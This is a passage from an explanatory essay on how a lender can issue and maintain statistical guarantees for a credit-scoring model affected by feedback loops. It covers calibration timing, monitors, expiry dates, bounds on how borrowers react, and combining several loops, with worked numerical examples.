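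Calibration takes time too. The cleanest method is to freeze the model, use it, and only then collect the calibration records. With one-year loans, the lender must wait at least a year for those records. If it refits its model every January, it will replace each model before it can finish calibrating it. It could update the model every three years, or it could try each new model on a small random share of applicants a year before adopting it for everyone.

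The chance of making an error also grows with each new guarantee. If the lender issues ten guarantees, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 50%. To keep that overall chance to 5%, the lender has to limit each guarantee's chance of error to 0.5%, which requires wider margins or more data.

### A narrower envelope or a larger world model

A lender that finds a loop can restrict its guarantee to conditions under which the loop has little effect, or it can include the loop in its world model and prove that the risk stays acceptable.

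#### Conditions, monitors and expiry

A restricted guarantee might read: "With 95% confidence, at most 10% of applicants will receive a loan and default, if the lender uses version 4 of the model with a cut-off of 0.90, charges no more than 12% interest, and receives between 10% and 20% of its applications from people with a score below 600. This guarantee expires on 31 December 2027 or at the next model update, whichever comes first."

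The lender needs a monitor for each condition that could fail without its knowledge, like the monitors Dalrymple and colleagues recommend for autonomous vehicles. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) that certifying a system once, before deployment, is a poor fit for vehicles, drones and robots whose models and surroundings keep changing.

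They recommend an established design called Simplex, in which a simple controller with proven safety properties takes over from a capable but unverified one when a monitored condition fails. Loan officers are a less reliable backup for a lender, because in Berg and colleagues' study, officers paid by volume manipulated ratings.

Monitors can also be slow or noisy. The lender gets about 83 applications a month. If the true share of low scores stays at 15%, the monthly figure will still fall outside the range of 10% to 20% about one month in five, by chance. A quarterly figure would do so only about one quarter in fifty, but it would take longer to show a real change. Defaults take up to a year to appear, so by the time they reveal a problem, the lender will have made another year's loans. Missed payments are an earlier but less reliable sign.

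The lender has to monitor income, rent payments or other substitutes for people's real traits. Zheng and colleagues make the related point that an intervention threshold engineers estimate from tests is useful evidence, but not proof of safety.

An expiry date covers slow changes that monitors may miss. In the example of accumulating defaults, the risk started at 8% and rose by one point a year, so a guarantee of 10% should last three years. In practice, the lender would use the fastest plausible rate of change. If the risk could rise by two points a year, the guarantee should expire after two years.

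When a guarantee lapses, the lender may not have to repeat the whole analysis. Zheng and colleagues propose linking each safety claim to its evidence and assumptions, so that after an update, engineers re-check only the claims that depend on what changed. If a new advertising campaign changes who applies, the lender has to re-check the group shares, but its separate bounds may still hold. A new model affects nearly all the claims. The proposal is a research agenda and does not settle the rules for deciding which evidence remains valid after a change.

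#### Modelling the loop

To include a loop in the world model, the lender has to describe how people react, though a range of possible reactions is enough. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that one guarantee can combine precise models of engineered parts, such as the approval rule, with looser models of social behaviour.

In the earlier example of risk-based pricing, 10% of high-risk borrowers default at the ordinary interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk raises the actual default rate by b points. Suppose the lender knows only that b lies between 0.2 and 0.5. If its first model predicts 10%, the actual default rate will be at most 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10, or 15%. This guarantee holds only until the lender retrains the model.

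If the lender keeps retraining, the default rate approaches 0.10/(1 − b), which is between 12.5% and 20%, so the lender can guarantee a rate of at most 20% for any number of updates. This guarantee is weaker but lasts longer, and it depends entirely on the range for b. If b could be as high as 0.9, the default rate could approach 100%, so the guarantee would be worthless.

Restricting the guarantee is usually better when the loop is slow, the lender can measure the relevant condition quickly, and stopping does little harm. It suits most sampling loops. Modelling the loop is better when the damage would occur before a monitor could detect it, as with loans that push people into debt. Modelling is also necessary when the system is supposed to change outcomes, as a sepsis alert is, because a guarantee restricted to cases without any reaction would exclude the patients who matter most.

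### Several loops at once

A simple way to combine loops is to add a margin for each, but the margins have to allow for interactions between the loops. Suppose the lender grants loans to everyone in a group, 10% of whom have no savings. A sampling loop raises that share to 40%, and an outcome loop starts when the lender introduces a surcharge.

| Borrowers | Default rate at the ordinary interest rate | Default rate with the surcharge |
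|---|---|---|
| With savings | 5% | 7% |
| Without savings | 15% | 25% |
| All, if 10% have no savings | 6% | 8.8% |
| All, if 40% have no savings | 9% | 14.2% |

The change in the mix alone adds 3 percentage points, and the surcharge alone adds 2.8. Adding both to the original 6% gives 11.8%, but the actual rate is 14.2% because the surcharge has the largest effect on the kind of people who have become more common. The lender could instead calculate an upper bound by adding the total variation distance for the change in mix, which is 30 points, and the surcharge's largest effect on anyone, which is 10 points, to the original 6%. The resulting bound of 46% is valid but too loose to be useful.

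The lender gets a much better guarantee by combining separate bounds with a limit on the mix of borrowers. If at most 7% of borrowers with savings and 25% of those without default under the surcharge, and at most 40% of borrowers have no savings, the overall default rate is at most 14.2%. This guarantee also covers an individual loop in which borrowers use up their savings, as long as the share without savings stays at or below 40% and the bounds still hold for borrowers who have moved between groups.

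A feature loop can undermine this arrangement by putting people in the wrong group. Suppose a quarter of the people without savings borrow money from relatives just before they apply, so that their bank balances look healthy. The lender then counts 70% of borrowers as having savings, and 9.6% of that group default instead of 7%. The lender should therefore define the groups by something harder to change at short notice, such as the average balance over the past year.

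The lender has to deal with the retraining loop first. If it normally refuses people without savings, it can't estimate the 25% figure for them until it has approved a random sample of them. It can then set the bounds for each group and each set of loan terms, and after that the limits on the group shares. If it estimates three of these quantities with 98% confidence each, it can be at least 94% confident that all three are right. The combined guarantee lapses as soon as any one of its conditions fails, so its expiry date has to be the earliest of the conditions' expiry dates.
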